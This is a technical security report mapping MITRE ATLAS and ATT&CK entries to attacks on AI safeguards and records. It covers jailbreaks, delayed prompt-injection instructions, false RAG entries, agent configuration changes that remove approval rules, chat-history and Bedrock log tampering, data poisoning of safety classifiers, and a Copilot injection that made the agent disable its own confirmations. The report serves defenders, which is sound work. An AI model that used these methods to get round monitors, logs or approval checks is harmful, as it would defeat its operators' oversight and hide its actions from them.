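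| AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hides instructions from people and filters | Evasion | Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0071 False RAG Entry Injection | Hides a false document inside a genuine database entry | Evasion | Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0073 Impersonation | Poses as a trusted person or organisation | Evasion | Enterprise | Realized |
| AML.T0074 Masquerading | Gives a malicious item a legitimate name or location | Evasion | Enterprise | Realized |
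| AML.T0076 Corrupt AI Model | Damages a malicious model file so that a scanner cannot read it | Evasion | Predictive, Generative, Agentic | Realized |
| AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes an agent's settings, including its safety settings | Impairment | Agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0092 Manipulate User LLM Chat History | Deletes or edits messages to cover tracks | Log tampering | Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated |
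| AML.T0094 Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Plants instructions that take effect later | Evasion | Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0097 Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion | Makes malware behave differently when someone is analysing it | Evasion | Enterprise | Realized |
| AML.T0107 Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Uses a software flaw to get round or disable a defence | Evasion or impairment | Enterprise | Demonstrated |
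| AML.T0109 AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Publishes a harmless component, then a malicious update | Evasion | Predictive, Generative, Agentic | Realized |
| AML.T0111 AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | Builds up a good reputation to get malicious components adopted | Evasion | Predictive, Generative, Agentic | Demonstrated |

Eleven of the fifteen techniques are forms of evasion. Only Modify AI Agent Configuration mainly impairs a defence, and only Manipulate User LLM Chat History mainly tampers with a record. Neither is labelled Realized, whereas six of the eleven evasion techniques are. This may mean that attackers rarely need to disable an AI safeguard because they can get past it. It could equally mean that few people have investigated such attacks, and the labels are not enough to tell which.

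Some of the names are misleading. In Corrupt AI Model, the attacker damages their own malicious file, not the victim's model as the name suggests. A scanner that tries to read the whole file fails, even though it is working as designed. The harmful code may still run before the victim's computer reaches the damaged part. MITRE advises using scanners that can handle files they can't fully read.

Delay Execution of LLM Instructions also leaves the defence intact. Some agents refuse to use certain tools while handling untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger. The attacker hides an instruction in that text for the agent to wait until the user's next request, when the restriction may no longer apply. The harmful tool call can then appear in the agent trace several steps after the text that caused it, next to an ordinary request. An investigator has to read further back to find the cause,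 even though nobody has altered the trace.

False RAG Entry Injection is an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages in a document store and gives them to the model. The attacker writes a genuine entry containing text that the model reads as a second document. MITRE notes that this gets past data monitoring tools, and that defenders cannot delete the false document directly because it is not a separate entry.

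In several other techniques, the defence is a person. A user is less likely to check an answer with a proper-looking citation, and a developer who vetted a software package when it was new may not vet later updates. These techniques fit the wider part of the definition but have little to do with AI-enabled security software.

### Modify AI Agent Configuration

This is the ATLAS entry that most clearly covers a disabled defence. MITRE files it under both Persistence, the tactic for keeping a foothold, and Defense Evasion.

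An agent's configuration determines how it behaves. It can include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the sources the agent may consult, the tools it may call and when it must ask a person for permission. If an attacker changes the configuration files, a single change outlasts the current session and affects every other agent that shares the files. MITRE specifically mentions attackers disabling the settings that stop an agent from taking harmful actions without human approval.

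The retailer's support assistant might need a person's approval for any refund above £50. An attacker could remove this rule from the configuration and then ask for a series of £400 refunds, which the agent would pay. The trace would record each refund accurately, but an investigator who compared it with the current configuration would find nothing wrong, because the rule would no longer be there. The evidence would be in the configuration's history, if the retailer keeps one.

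Another ATLAS entry, Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001, Demonstrated), covers an attacker who steals the small file that keeps an administrator logged in and may then be able to change an agent's configuration without a password. In Escape to Host (AML.T0105, Demonstrated), an attacker disables an agent's safety features or confirmations so that its tools run on the main computer instead of in an isolated environment.

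The entry does not mention logging or tracing among the settings an attacker might change. An analyst could reasonably count a tracing switch as one of the "security controls" in the description, particularly when it is in the same file as the approval rules. But a reader looking for log tampering would have no reason to look here. The entry's only platform label is Agentic AI, so it does not formally cover cases where someone switches off an operator's filter on a chatbot without tools.

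### Manipulate User LLM Chat History

MITRE describes this technique as a way for attackers "to cover the tracks of their malicious behavior". They delete or edit messages, or start new conversations, to hide either a lasting change to how the model behaves or an attempt to get private information about the user out of it.

The first is easiest to see in an assistant with a memory, a store of facts and preferences that it carries from one conversation to the next. An attacker can get the assistant to save a malicious instruction in that memory, which is a separate technique called AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080, Demonstrated). If the attacker then deletes the conversation where this happened, the instruction still works, but the user can no longer see where it came from.

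To do this, the attacker needs either the login tokens for the service behind the chat or direct access to the victim's chat window. MITRE adds that many chat programs, especially desktop ones, load the history only when the user opens a conversation. A message the attacker injects into an open conversation may therefore not appear on the victim's screen. The record is complete and only the screen is out of date, so this second effect is not tampering. Closing and reopening the conversation should reveal the injected message, but won't restore one the attacker has deleted.

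Whether the technique counts as log tampering depends on who relies on the history. For a private user, it may be the only record. A company that runs the service may also have a model-invocation log, which an attacker with access to the chat window could not normally reach. In that case, the deletion misleads the user but barely hinders an investigator. It can even help the investigator, because a message that appears in the invocation log but not in the chat history is a good sign that somebody deleted it, though that may have been the user. The entry covers only the user's chat history, and applying it to agent traces or invocation logs would ignore their different owners and access rights.

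ATT&CK treats deleting a command history as Stealth, and by that precedent editing a chat history would probably belong there too.

### Jailbreaks and exploits

LLM Jailbreak mostly covers attacks made through prompts. An attacker gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to withhold by asking it to play a role, disguising the request as fiction, or leading up to it over several messages. This is evasion, because the safeguard fails but is still in place.

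MITRE's definition also includes "modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone with full access to them can retrain the model to refuse less, edit it directly or remove the guardrails that came with it. MITRE notes that this applies to openly published models and to models to which an attacker has gained full access.

Someone who downloads a published model and removes its refusals on a home computer has not impaired anyone else's defence, but an attacker who replaces the model in a company's live service with such a version has disabled a safeguard that the company and its customers depend on. ATLAS gives both acts the same number as a cleverly worded prompt, and a single label, Realized, covers all three. A team that counts jailbreaks by ATLAS number therefore cannot tell how many involved a changed model.

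The ATLAS entry Exploitation for Defense Evasion contains nothing specific to AI. The attacker uses a programming error to get past a security feature, or a flaw in the security software itself to "disable or circumvent" it. MITRE added the entry in January 2026, citing ATT&CK's T1211. The ATLAS entry still combines the two acts that ATT&CK has since divided between T1211 and T1687.

### Attacks on safeguards filed under other tactics

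A search limited to Defense Evasion misses several relevant entries because MITRE files techniques by the attacker's goal, and attackers often disable safeguards to achieve a different goal.

The most interesting technique is Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046, Feasible), under the Impact tactic. The attacker floods a system with material that triggers false detections. For agents, MITRE describes a flood of minor events that someone has to audit, or of actions that need human approval. MITRE lists the harm as wasted time, but the effect on monitoring could be worse. A reviewer who has approved two hundred trivial requests in a morning is likely to approve the next one without reading it. The human check would then have stopped working, even though no setting had changed and every record was accurate. This arguably counts as defence impairment, if the term is read broadly to include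 degrading a monitoring system.

Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003, Demonstrated), which MITRE added on 31 July 2026, covers changes to the templates that arrange instructions and user messages before they reach a model. Some model files include these templates alongside the weights. An attacker who edits the template can change which instructions take precedence, or add new ones, without altering the weights, so a check of the weights alone would miss the change. Comparing the whole file's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) with a trusted copy's would reveal it.

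Other entries mention safeguards in passing. In Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103, Realized), under Execution, attackers launch their own agent in the victim's systems and may switch off user interactions so that nothing blocks it. Implementation (AML.T0110.001, Realized), a sub-technique of AI Agent Tool Poisoning, covers tools that do their normal job while secretly doing something else, which can include weakening security controls. In AI Agent (AML.T0108, Demonstrated), under Command and Control, attackers use the victim's agent to run commands and may tell it not to report its actions to the user. This deceives the user, but the trace should still contain the actions if separate software writes it.

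### Logging, telemetry and monitoring in ATLAS

In ATLAS's techniques, logs appear mainly as something attackers want to find or read. Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063, Demonstrated) covers details such as a model's confidence scores, which attackers can find in logs and use to improve an attack. AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035, Realized) covers stealing models and data, including telemetry from a model's use. In Cloud Service Discovery (AML.T0075, Realized), attackers list the services running in a cloud account. MITRE's examples include security monitoring as well as logging services such as AWS CloudTrail and Google Cloud Audit Logs. An intruder who knows which logs exist could then disable them, but ATLAS has no technique for this.

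The main logging mitigation among ATLAS's 37 is AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024). MITRE recommends recording the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends recording intermediate steps and decisions, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. An organisation that followed this advice could reconstruct most incidents.

MITRE also argues that logging discourages attackers from using AI resources if they want to remain undetected. That seems right, but logging also gives these attackers a reason to turn it off, which the AI Telemetry Logging mitigation does not address. The mitigation has no counterpart to ATT&CK's advice on forwarding Windows event logs and restricting access to them, and it does not recommend limiting who can turn logging off or alerting when the records stop. A team that followed only this mitigation could have a complete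 trace that the agent itself can alter.

Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) recommends logging the decisions that guardrails make. However, the link in that entry gives the number AML.M0021, which belongs to Generative AI Guidelines, a mitigation about instructions to the model. The error hardly matters to a person reading the page, but a program that imports the links could connect guardrail logging to the wrong control.

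The mitigation that does most to protect a record is Memory Hardening (AML.M0031), which covers agents' saved preferences, conversation summaries and stored chat history. MITRE recommends:

- checking who is allowed to read or change the memory;
- recording the source of every update;
- keeping earlier versions that are known to be good, so that defenders can undo suspicious changes;
- auditing security-relevant reads and writes.

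These measures would help against an attacker who edits a chat history, because the operator could see the edit and restore the original. Their main purpose is to stop corrupted memories from influencing an agent later, but nearly all of them would work equally well on an agent trace, where they would fill much of the gap in AI Telemetry Logging. ATLAS also recommends checksums for models and other AI artifacts (AML.M0014) and a complete history of changes to datasets (AML.M0025). MITRE therefore already has the right tools for detecting tampering, but it applies them to the memories, models and datasets that shape a model's behaviour rather than to the records of what the model did.

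The early case studies add little. None of the summaries of the first eighteen mentions an attacker interfering with a log, though one, on the facial recognition company Clearview AI, lists monitoring and auditing among the ordinary precautions that AI systems need. In that case, a badly configured code repository had allowed an outside researcher to register an account and reach production passwords and keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. These eighteen cases are weak evidence about how attackers treat the logs of today's agents, because they cover events between 2016 and 2023 and most of them involve classifiers.

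### The mismatch with ATT&CK's new tactics

Each ATLAS tactic refers to at most one ATT&CK tactic. Defense Evasion in ATLAS refers to TA0005, which ATT&CK renamed Stealth in April 2026 when it split its own Defense Evasion tactic in two. None of the 16 ATLAS tactics refers to the other half, TA0112, Defense Impairment. MITRE had not updated the reference in ATLAS 2026.07, although it changed some entries in that version as late as 31 July, three months after the split.

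Leaving the reference unchanged is defensible. If it can name only one tactic, Stealth is the right choice, because eleven of the fifteen techniques are evasion. But software that uses the reference to combine the two frameworks will also put Modify AI Agent Configuration under Stealth, although an attacker using that technique may be disabling a safeguard. It will also leave the Defense Impairment column without any ATLAS techniques. A manager looking at the resulting chart could easily conclude that nobody disables the defences of AI systems, when the column is empty only because no reference points to it.

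References from individual ATLAS techniques to ATT&CK do not solve the problem, because only four of the fifteen techniques have one: Impersonation, Masquerading, Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion and Exploitation for Defense Evasion. No technique in ATLAS 2026.07 refers to T1685, ATT&CK's main entry for disabling tools and tampering with logs, or to its predecessors, T1562 and T1070. An analyst therefore has to connect a disabled agent safeguard to T1685 by hand. At least one existing reference also appears to be wrong. ATLAS's entry for exploiting software flaws to steal passwords (AML.T0106) refers to T1211, as Exploitation for Defense Evasion does, but T1211 has never covered password theft.

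ATLAS 2026.07 predates ATT&CK v20, so teams that combine the frameworks should record the release of each one.

ATLAS numbers should also keep their "AML." prefix. Without it, Defense Evasion in ATLAS has the same number as Discovery in ATT&CK (TA0007), and Execution in ATLAS has the same number as Stealth in ATT&CK (TA0005). In a spreadsheet without the prefix, an attacker running malicious code would be recorded as one hiding from a working defence.

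## Which of the general techniques apply to AI services in the cloud?

Most of the general techniques apply to cloud AI services with little reinterpretation. MITRE names no AI service in the v19 text of Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002), but the entry fits an intruder who turns off logging of calls to a hosted model. Investigators have seen intruders do this on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted language models. They have also seen many accounts where the intruder didn't need to, because the customer had never turned logging on.

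### Matching ATT&CK to stolen model access

The main evidence comes from LLMjacking, the security company Sysdig's name for running models on somebody else's cloud account. The thief usually starts with a leaked access key, finds out which models the account can use, and requests access to more if necessary. They then send prompts or sell the access. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) estimates that, in the worst case, this could cost the account owner over $46,000 a day with the models of the time.

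ATT&CK already has entries for most of these steps. AWS publishes its own versions of some of them, with details for its services. Its *Resource Hijacking* treats LLMjacking as a form of Cloud Service Hijacking, under the Impact tactic. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on Bedrock links refused model calls to Valid Accounts, the technique for using stolen credentials, and links repeated failures to list the available models to Cloud Infrastructure Discovery. Splunk classifies deleting Bedrock's logging configuration as Disable or Modify Cloud Log, as does the alert in Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Bedrock model invocation logging deletion*, which gives the technique's current number, T1685.002.

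AWS's own entry on disabled cloud logs, *Impair Defenses* (still numbered T1562.008), is less helpful here. It lists seven events for defenders to look for, but none of them concerns Bedrock. AWS last edited the entry in May 2025, eight months after Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported intruders deleting Bedrock's logging configuration. A team that copied the list into its detection rules would miss that attack. The list does include deleting stored logs and changing how long AWS keeps them, which MITRE's examples leave out.

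Many LLMjacking attackers only check the logging setting. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS case studies, lists this step under Discovery in the LLMjacking case study. That placement seems right, since checking a setting doesn't change it.

### What the providers record

Bedrock doesn't keep the content of model calls unless the customer turns on logging. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the log can contain the full prompt and response, the time, the model, the amount of text and the identity of the caller. The customer can send the log to S3 (Amazon's file storage), CloudWatch Logs (a searchable log service) or both.

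A customer who turns the log on may still have gaps in it. The setting applies to one Region, AWS's name for a group of data centres in one area, so a customer who turned logging on in Virginia may have no record of prompts sent in Oregon. This matters because the intruders Brucato described tried the Regions where Bedrock was available. The log also covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. AWS notes that it does not currently capture calls through bedrock-mantle, another endpoint that accepts some of the same kinds of request. An intruder with the right permissions could therefore use a model without appearing in the log or changing any setting. Under MITRE's definitions this would be Stealth, because the log is working as designed.

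Azure, Microsoft's cloud, records even less about a conversation. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* explains that Azure automatically keeps its activity log, a control-plane log, and some usage measurements. To collect more detailed "resource logs", the customer must create a diagnostic setting that tells Azure where to send them. Microsoft's reference for Azure in China lists four categories of these logs, including one for audits and one for requests and responses.

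The "Request and Response Logs" from Microsoft's AI platform leave out the inputs and outputs, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, a guide to collecting the platform's logs. To get those, the customer has to put a separate product, API Management, in front of the model and log the traffic there. When Journey of the Geek (2023), a blog that covers Azure, tested the logs, the entries didn't identify the caller either. An update of January 2024 reports that Microsoft had added the caller's ID.

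An intruder with a valid key can bypass a gateway that records prompts if the model also accepts direct calls. Azure's own logs will then show the request but not its text.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log on by default? | No | No, apart from the activity log and usage measurements |
| What can it record? | Prompts, responses, caller, model, time and amount of text | Details of each request, without the prompt or response unless the customer adds API Management |
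| Where do the records go? | S3 or CloudWatch Logs, in the customer's own account and the same Region | Wherever the diagnostic setting sends them |
| Who can change the setting? | Anyone with Bedrock's permissions to overwrite or delete the logging configuration | Anyone with the Monitoring Contributor role or an equivalent |
| Does the change leave a trace? | Yes, in CloudTrail, AWS's control-plane log | It should appear in the activity log |

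Microsoft requires the "Monitoring Contributor" role for changing diagnostic settings. The name sounds harmless, and an organisation could easily give the role to people who only maintain dashboards.

The evidence for Google's Vertex AI concerns the logging system around the model. *Blinding the Watchmen*, a study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, examines Google Cloud Logging, which collects logs from all of a customer's Google Cloud resources. Google keeps essential administrative records in a built-in store that nobody can disable, change or delete. The study doesn't cover Vertex AI's own settings, including whether it records prompts by default, where it stores them and which permission allows someone to change this. A Vertex AI customer would need to check these settings before relying on what follows.

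### Five attacks on cloud logging, applied to model calls

Unit 42 describes five ways to defeat CloudTrail and Google Cloud Logging. They are demonstrations rather than incidents, and none involves an AI service, so their effect on model-invocation logs has to be inferred by comparing how the logging systems work.

#### Stopping the log

In CloudTrail, an intruder stops a "trail", the setting that copies events to long-term storage. On Google's cloud, they disable a similar setting called a "sink". The closest equivalent on Bedrock is deleting the logging configuration.

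Bedrock's logging and CloudTrail's are turned on and off separately. If an intruder deletes Bedrock's logging configuration, CloudTrail still records each model call, as Sysdig found, but with only the model's name and no details of the prompt. If the intruder stops the CloudTrail trail but leaves Bedrock's logging on, Bedrock still records every prompt.

AWS lets customers choose which kinds of data to log, so an intruder could also leave logging on but overwrite the configuration to log images but not text. Someone who checked only whether logging was on would find nothing wrong.

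#### Deleting the destination

S3 stores files in containers called buckets, and an intruder has to empty a bucket before deleting it. This destroys the old prompts and prevents new ones from being saved there. A customer who also sends the log to CloudWatch Logs has a second copy, except of very long prompts and binary data such as images, which go only to S3. Google's customers have more time to react because a log bucket stays pending for seven days before it is deleted. They can also lock the bucket so that nobody can delete it until its entries have reached the end of their retention period.

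An article in The Hacker News (2026) by Eli Shparaga of the security company XM Cyber describes a quieter variant, in which the intruder leaves the bucket in place and deletes only the files or log streams that contain evidence of a jailbreak. CloudTrail would still show that the calls took place, so Shparaga overstates the effect when he writes that this eliminates the trail "entirely", though he may well be right about the content of the calls.

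The deletion itself may also go unrecorded. AWS automatically keeps a 90-day history of administrative events that nobody can delete, but this history leaves out "data events", which include operations on individual files in S3. Unless the customer has set up a trail to record data events, an investigator may find some log files missing and no record of who deleted them.

#### Deleting the router

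A trail or a sink is a separate object that carries records from the service to storage, and an intruder can delete it. Bedrock has no such object for its invocation log. A single configuration turns the log on and sets its destination, so deleting that configuration removes the route to storage and stops the log. On Azure, the diagnostic setting carries the records to storage. Deleting it leaves stored records intact but stops new ones from arriving.

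This makes Unit 42's risk ratings hard to apply to Bedrock. Unit 42 considers stopping a log highly likely to be malicious and deleting a router much less so, presumably because administrators routinely remove old routers. On Bedrock, the same call could be either action. Palo Alto Networks rates its alert for that call as low severity.

Unit 42 describes intruders who redirect logs to their own account to watch what the victim does. Shparaga describes the same attack on Bedrock, with the intruder sending the prompts to "a bucket they control". For Bedrock logs, however, AWS accepts only destinations in the same account and Region. The attack could still work if the intruder controls a bucket inside the victim's account and copies the files out from there, but this takes more work than redirecting CloudTrail and leaves more traces.

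The same call would turn logging on in an account where it had been off, which would let the intruder read other people's prompts. T1685.002 fits this poorly because it is about limiting what a service collects.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes a rule that detects both deletion and overwriting of the logging configuration. If someone has overwritten it, Elastic advises checking that the organisation owns and monitors the new destination. Given AWS's restriction, ownership alone proves little, and it is more useful to check who can read the bucket.

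#### Substituting the encryption key

Customers can choose the key that encrypts a CloudTrail trail's log files. In Unit 42's demonstration, the intruder replaces this key with one from their own account and then withdraws CloudTrail's access to it. CloudTrail can no longer write its logs, and the settings page shows "Bucket access denied". Nothing is wrong with the bucket, so an administrator could spend a long time looking in the wrong place. In the version of this attack on Google's cloud, the customer can no longer read the logs, and trying to restore the old key fails.

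Bedrock is less exposed to this exact attack. The logging configuration that Brucato reproduces specifies a bucket and a log group but no key. Encryption is set on the bucket, and if the customer uses their own key there, the key's policy must let Bedrock use it. An intruder who removed that permission would probably stop new entries from reaching S3, while older ones stayed readable. An alert triggered only by changes to Bedrock's logging configuration would not go off.

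#### Poisoning the log

In log poisoning, the intruder downloads a stored log file, removes or changes some events and uploads it over the original. Bedrock delivers logs to S3 as compressed files that each hold a batch of calls, so the method should work on them too. An intruder with the right storage permissions could delete the record of a single jailbreak or change it to name another user.

CloudTrail's log-file validation would expose such a change, but it is on by default only for trails that customers create in AWS's web console. AWS describes no equivalent for Bedrock's invocation log. An investigator can still compare the two logs, since both include an identifier for each request. If a call appears in CloudTrail but not in the invocation log, the cause could be tampering or one of the gaps described above. The comparison can't reveal whether somebody has reworded a logged prompt.

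A thief using stolen credentials can also mislead investigators by putting false labels on requests, without altering any stored log file. AWS lets callers label a request, for example with a team's name, and these labels are the only part of the log entry that Bedrock doesn't fill in itself. A company that sorts its model costs by label could blame the wrong department, although the caller's identity in the same entry would still show that the stolen credentials were used.

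### What investigators found after LLMjacking

Most investigations come from companies that sell protection against this kind of theft, and few of these companies say how many accounts they examined. Sysdig published the first report, by Brucato, in May 2024 and its second in September. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* covers incidents at its clients in 2024 and a honeypot, an account the company deliberately exposed to see what thieves would do with it. Wiz identified a group that tried to use Bedrock in several AWS environments in November 2024.

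There are two newer cases. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs an intrusion of 28 November 2025. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* relays an investigation by FortiGuard Labs, the research team of the security company Fortinet, that was circulating in September 2026.

| Investigation | Accounts | What intruders did about the invocation log | What investigators could see |
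|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso, clients, from February 2024 | Several incidents, number not given | Not reported; logging was off at every client | Model calls, but no prompts |
| Brucato, May 2024 | Not given | Looked up the setting | Model calls and the thieves' script for testing keys |
| Permiso, honeypot, June to August 2024 | One | Some looked up the setting | Prompts and responses from more than 75,000 calls |
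| Sysdig, September 2024 | Not given | Some looked up the setting, and some deleted it | Prompts where logging stayed on; only calls and model names after a deletion |
| Wiz, November 2024 | Several | Not reported | Attempts that the customers' access policies blocked |
| Brucato and Clark, November 2025 | One | Looked up the setting and found logging off | Calls to nine models |
| Red Sky Alliance, 2026 | One | No change reported | A new user, a model subscription and model calls |

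Only Sysdig's report of September 2024 describes intruders deleting the logging configuration. It shows that the attack happens, but not how common it is. The later cases don't show that the attack has become rare, because an intruder who finds logging off has nothing to delete. In the 2025 intrusion, the attacker gained administrator rights within eight minutes and used 19 identities in the account, so they could probably have deleted the configuration if there had been one.

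T1685.002 does not cover logs that the customer never turned on. Counts of T1685.002 will therefore understate how often investigators lack the prompts. Changing the logging settings would fix that problem, while a better framework entry would do little.

Turning the log on may also deter some thieves. Many of them manage their stolen keys with a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which by default won't use an AWS key if invocation logging is on. According to Brucato, its makers present this as a privacy measure. This default supports MITRE's argument in ATLAS that logging deters attackers, but the deletions Sysdig saw suggest that it deters only thieves who lack permission to turn it off.

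The same behaviour makes the captured prompts a biased sample. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed involved role-play, and almost all of those Permiso captured were sexual role-play, apparently for a commercial chatbot service. But both companies could read only the prompts of thieves who hadn't checked for logging or didn't care about it. More careful thieves may use the models for something else, and nobody has a comparable record of their prompts.

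CloudTrail alone can still support a fairly good reconstruction. In a walk-through of one misuse case, AWS traces an intruder from a failed attempt to create a user at 15:53 to a console login at 15:59, a listing of the available models in a different Region at 17:20, and the first model call at 17:25. The same role and IP address connect the events. From these records, the victim can learn who used which model and when, which is enough to dispute a bill but not to determine whether the intruder used the model to write malware.

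Such calls are easy to miss in CloudTrail for two reasons. AWS labels them "readOnly" because they change nothing in the account, so an analyst who filters the history for changes will not see them. Calls made through Converse, a newer way of calling Bedrock models, are also logged under their own event name, so a rule that matches only the older InvokeModel event will miss them. Sysdig saw attackers adopt Converse within 30 days of its announcement.

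### Records that only the provider can see

An intruder can't change some records, such as AWS's 90-day event history and Google's built-in store of administrative records, because the customer can't change them either. These should record that somebody disabled a log, but they don't hold prompts, so they can't replace the log that the intruder disabled.

Providers evidently see more than they show customers. Permiso published the honeypot's key on the code-sharing site GitHub on 25 June 2024, and thieves were trying it within minutes. AWS noticed the exposed key the same day and notified Permiso. On 1 August it restricted what the key could do, but the restriction did not yet cover Bedrock. AWS stopped the misuse of the models on 6 August, about 42 days after it began and 35 hours after calls rose into the thousands.

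AWS must have had its own signal to act on, one that an intruder in the account could not have deleted. But Permiso received a support case and an email, and its description of the prompts comes from the honeypot's invocation log. Permiso later gave copies of that log to AWS and to Anthropic, whose models the thieves were using. This may mean that neither company had kept the prompts, or only that neither had looked for them. Either way, a customer without an invocation log should not rely on the provider for the missing text.

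A company that runs an openly published model on its own servers has no provider-side record of model calls. The program that serves the model writes its log to disk, so ATT&CK's entries for ordinary machines apply. Stopping the agent that forwards the log falls under T1685, and interfering with the Linux audit system falls under T1685.004. Clear Linux or Mac System Logs (T1685.006) is a looser match, because a model server's log belongs to an application and may be stored apart from the system's logs. If the server runs in a container, an isolated package that operators routinely delete and replace, any log kept only inside it is lost when the container is deleted. An intruder who deletes the container may look like an administrator installing an update.

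Both situations can occur in the same cloud account. After using Bedrock, the intruder in the 2025 case rented a machine with eight graphics processors at the victim's expense, for $32.77 an hour. CloudTrail could show that the machine existed, but a model running on it would not have appeared in Bedrock's invocation log. The intruder shut the machine down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark could not establish whether the intruder meant to train a model or resell the computing power.

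## Which attacks on an AI system's safeguards and records lack an entry of their own?

Three kinds of attack on AI safeguards and records have no adequate entry: writing false steps into an agent trace, planting text in logs for an AI monitor to read, and breaking the link between a user's request and an agent's action. Several others lack a dedicated entry but fit a broader one well enough. These findings are based on ATLAS 2026.07 and the v20 text of ATT&CK's Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and a later release could change any of them.

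### A test for a gap

No catalogue lists every variant of every attack, so it is easy to find attacks without an entry. Most of them don't matter. An attack is a gap worth reporting if it meets three conditions:

- it acts on an identifiable safeguard or record;
- no current entry describes it;
- a new entry would change what a defender collects or does.

The first condition excludes general harm to an AI system. In the ATLAS entry Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031, Realized), for example, attackers feed a model bad inputs until people lose confidence in it, but they don't target a particular safeguard or record. The third condition excludes entries that would only add a product name. A separate technique for each cloud provider's invocation log would change little, because Disable or Modify Cloud Log already covers the act and a defender would still look for a change to a logging setting.

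MITRE itself seems to apply something like the third condition. In December 2025 it added AI Service API (AML.T0096), in which attackers hide their commands to a compromised machine in ordinary traffic to an AI service. In June 2026 it added AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114), in which malware does much the same through the service's public web page. Both techniques serve the same purpose, but the web version may need no account or key, so defenders have to look at browser automation and the text of prompts instead.

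The second condition is harder to apply because some entries are broad enough to describe almost anything. The table therefore uses three verdicts. "Named entry" means that the entry's text describes the act against this kind of safeguard or record. "Covered by analogy" means that a broader entry fits, and most of its advice still works when applied to the AI component instead of the one MITRE had in mind. "Missing" means that the nearest entry at most gives the attack a name, and its advice would do little against it.

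| Attack | Nearest entry | Verdict | What a separate entry would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening a guardrail's configuration | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools | Covered by analogy | Which setting changes and permissions to watch |
| Degrading a safety classifier through its training data | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Covered by analogy | Very little |
| Changing an agent's instructions or approval rules | AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Named entry | Nothing; the entry exists |
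| Truncating an agent trace | T1685 | Covered by analogy | Which trace collectors to watch |
| Falsifying an agent trace | T1685 | Missing | Defenders would keep a second record of tool calls and compare the two |
| Altering conversation history that serves as evidence | AML.T0092 Manipulate User LLM Chat History | Named entry | Nothing; the entry exists |
| Altering an agent's memory that serves as evidence | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | Covered by analogy | Investigators would preserve old versions as evidence |
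| Planting text in logs that an AI monitor will read | AML.T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection | Missing | Defenders would keep the raw log and check it by other means |
| Removing the link between a user's request and an agent's action | AML.T0108 AI Agent | Missing | Every action would carry an identifier for the request behind it |

### Attacks on the safeguards

The article by Eli Shparaga of XM Cyber, which describes attacks on Bedrock's invocation log, also covers Bedrock's guardrails. An intruder with permission to update a guardrail can lower its thresholds or remove topics from its blocked list, and one with permission to delete it can remove the protection altogether. The article describes what the permissions allow and doesn't show that intruders have used them this way.

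Modify AI Agent Configuration applies only to agents, so T1685 is a better fit for guardrails in general. MITRE's examples of T1685 include the Cutting Edge campaign, in which attackers edited the exclusion list of an integrity checker on Ivanti's remote-access devices. An intruder who exempts attachments from a guardrail does much the same thing. MITRE's advice to look for unexpected exclusions and restrict permissions applies directly to guardrails. Its advice to look for missing data is less useful, because a guardrail with a lower threshold still runs and writes its log. The tampering would reduce the share of inputs that the guardrail blocks, but a drop could also mean that users were behaving better.

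An attacker who can add or relabel a safety classifier's training examples may teach it that one kind of attack is harmless, without changing its settings. Developers train these classifiers on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and some retrain them on live traffic and user reports. MITRE's Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020, Realized) covers every step of this attack, including manipulation of the feedback that ends up in the training data.

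Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A larger training set did not dilute the effect, contrary to what people had expected. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Because they studied language models that misbehaved after a trigger phrase, their result shows that a small amount of poison can be enough, but not how much it would take to compromise a safety classifier.

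Attackers may also have tampered with data that defenders share. In an ATLAS case from 2020, the security company McAfee noticed a surge of reports about one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. Somebody had used a program to produce mutated copies of the same file. Some of the copies didn't run but still counted as members of the family. The case doesn't establish why the person did this, or whether any detector got worse as a result.

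A new entry for poisoned safety classifiers would add little, because ATLAS already recommends cleaning training data, recording where it came from and testing the finished model for hidden triggers. However, MITRE doesn't list Training Data Poisoning under Defense Evasion, so a team that reviews only that tactic will miss it. A cross-reference would fix this more simply than a new entry would.

Changing an agent's approval rules is the clearest example of an attack with its own entry, and it doesn't require a stolen password. *GitHub Copilot: Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (Rehberger, 2025) showed that hidden instructions could make a coding assistant edit its own settings file and switch off the confirmations it normally asked for, so that it could run commands without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. The agent could write to the file that restricted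 it, and operators can check any agent for the same weakness.

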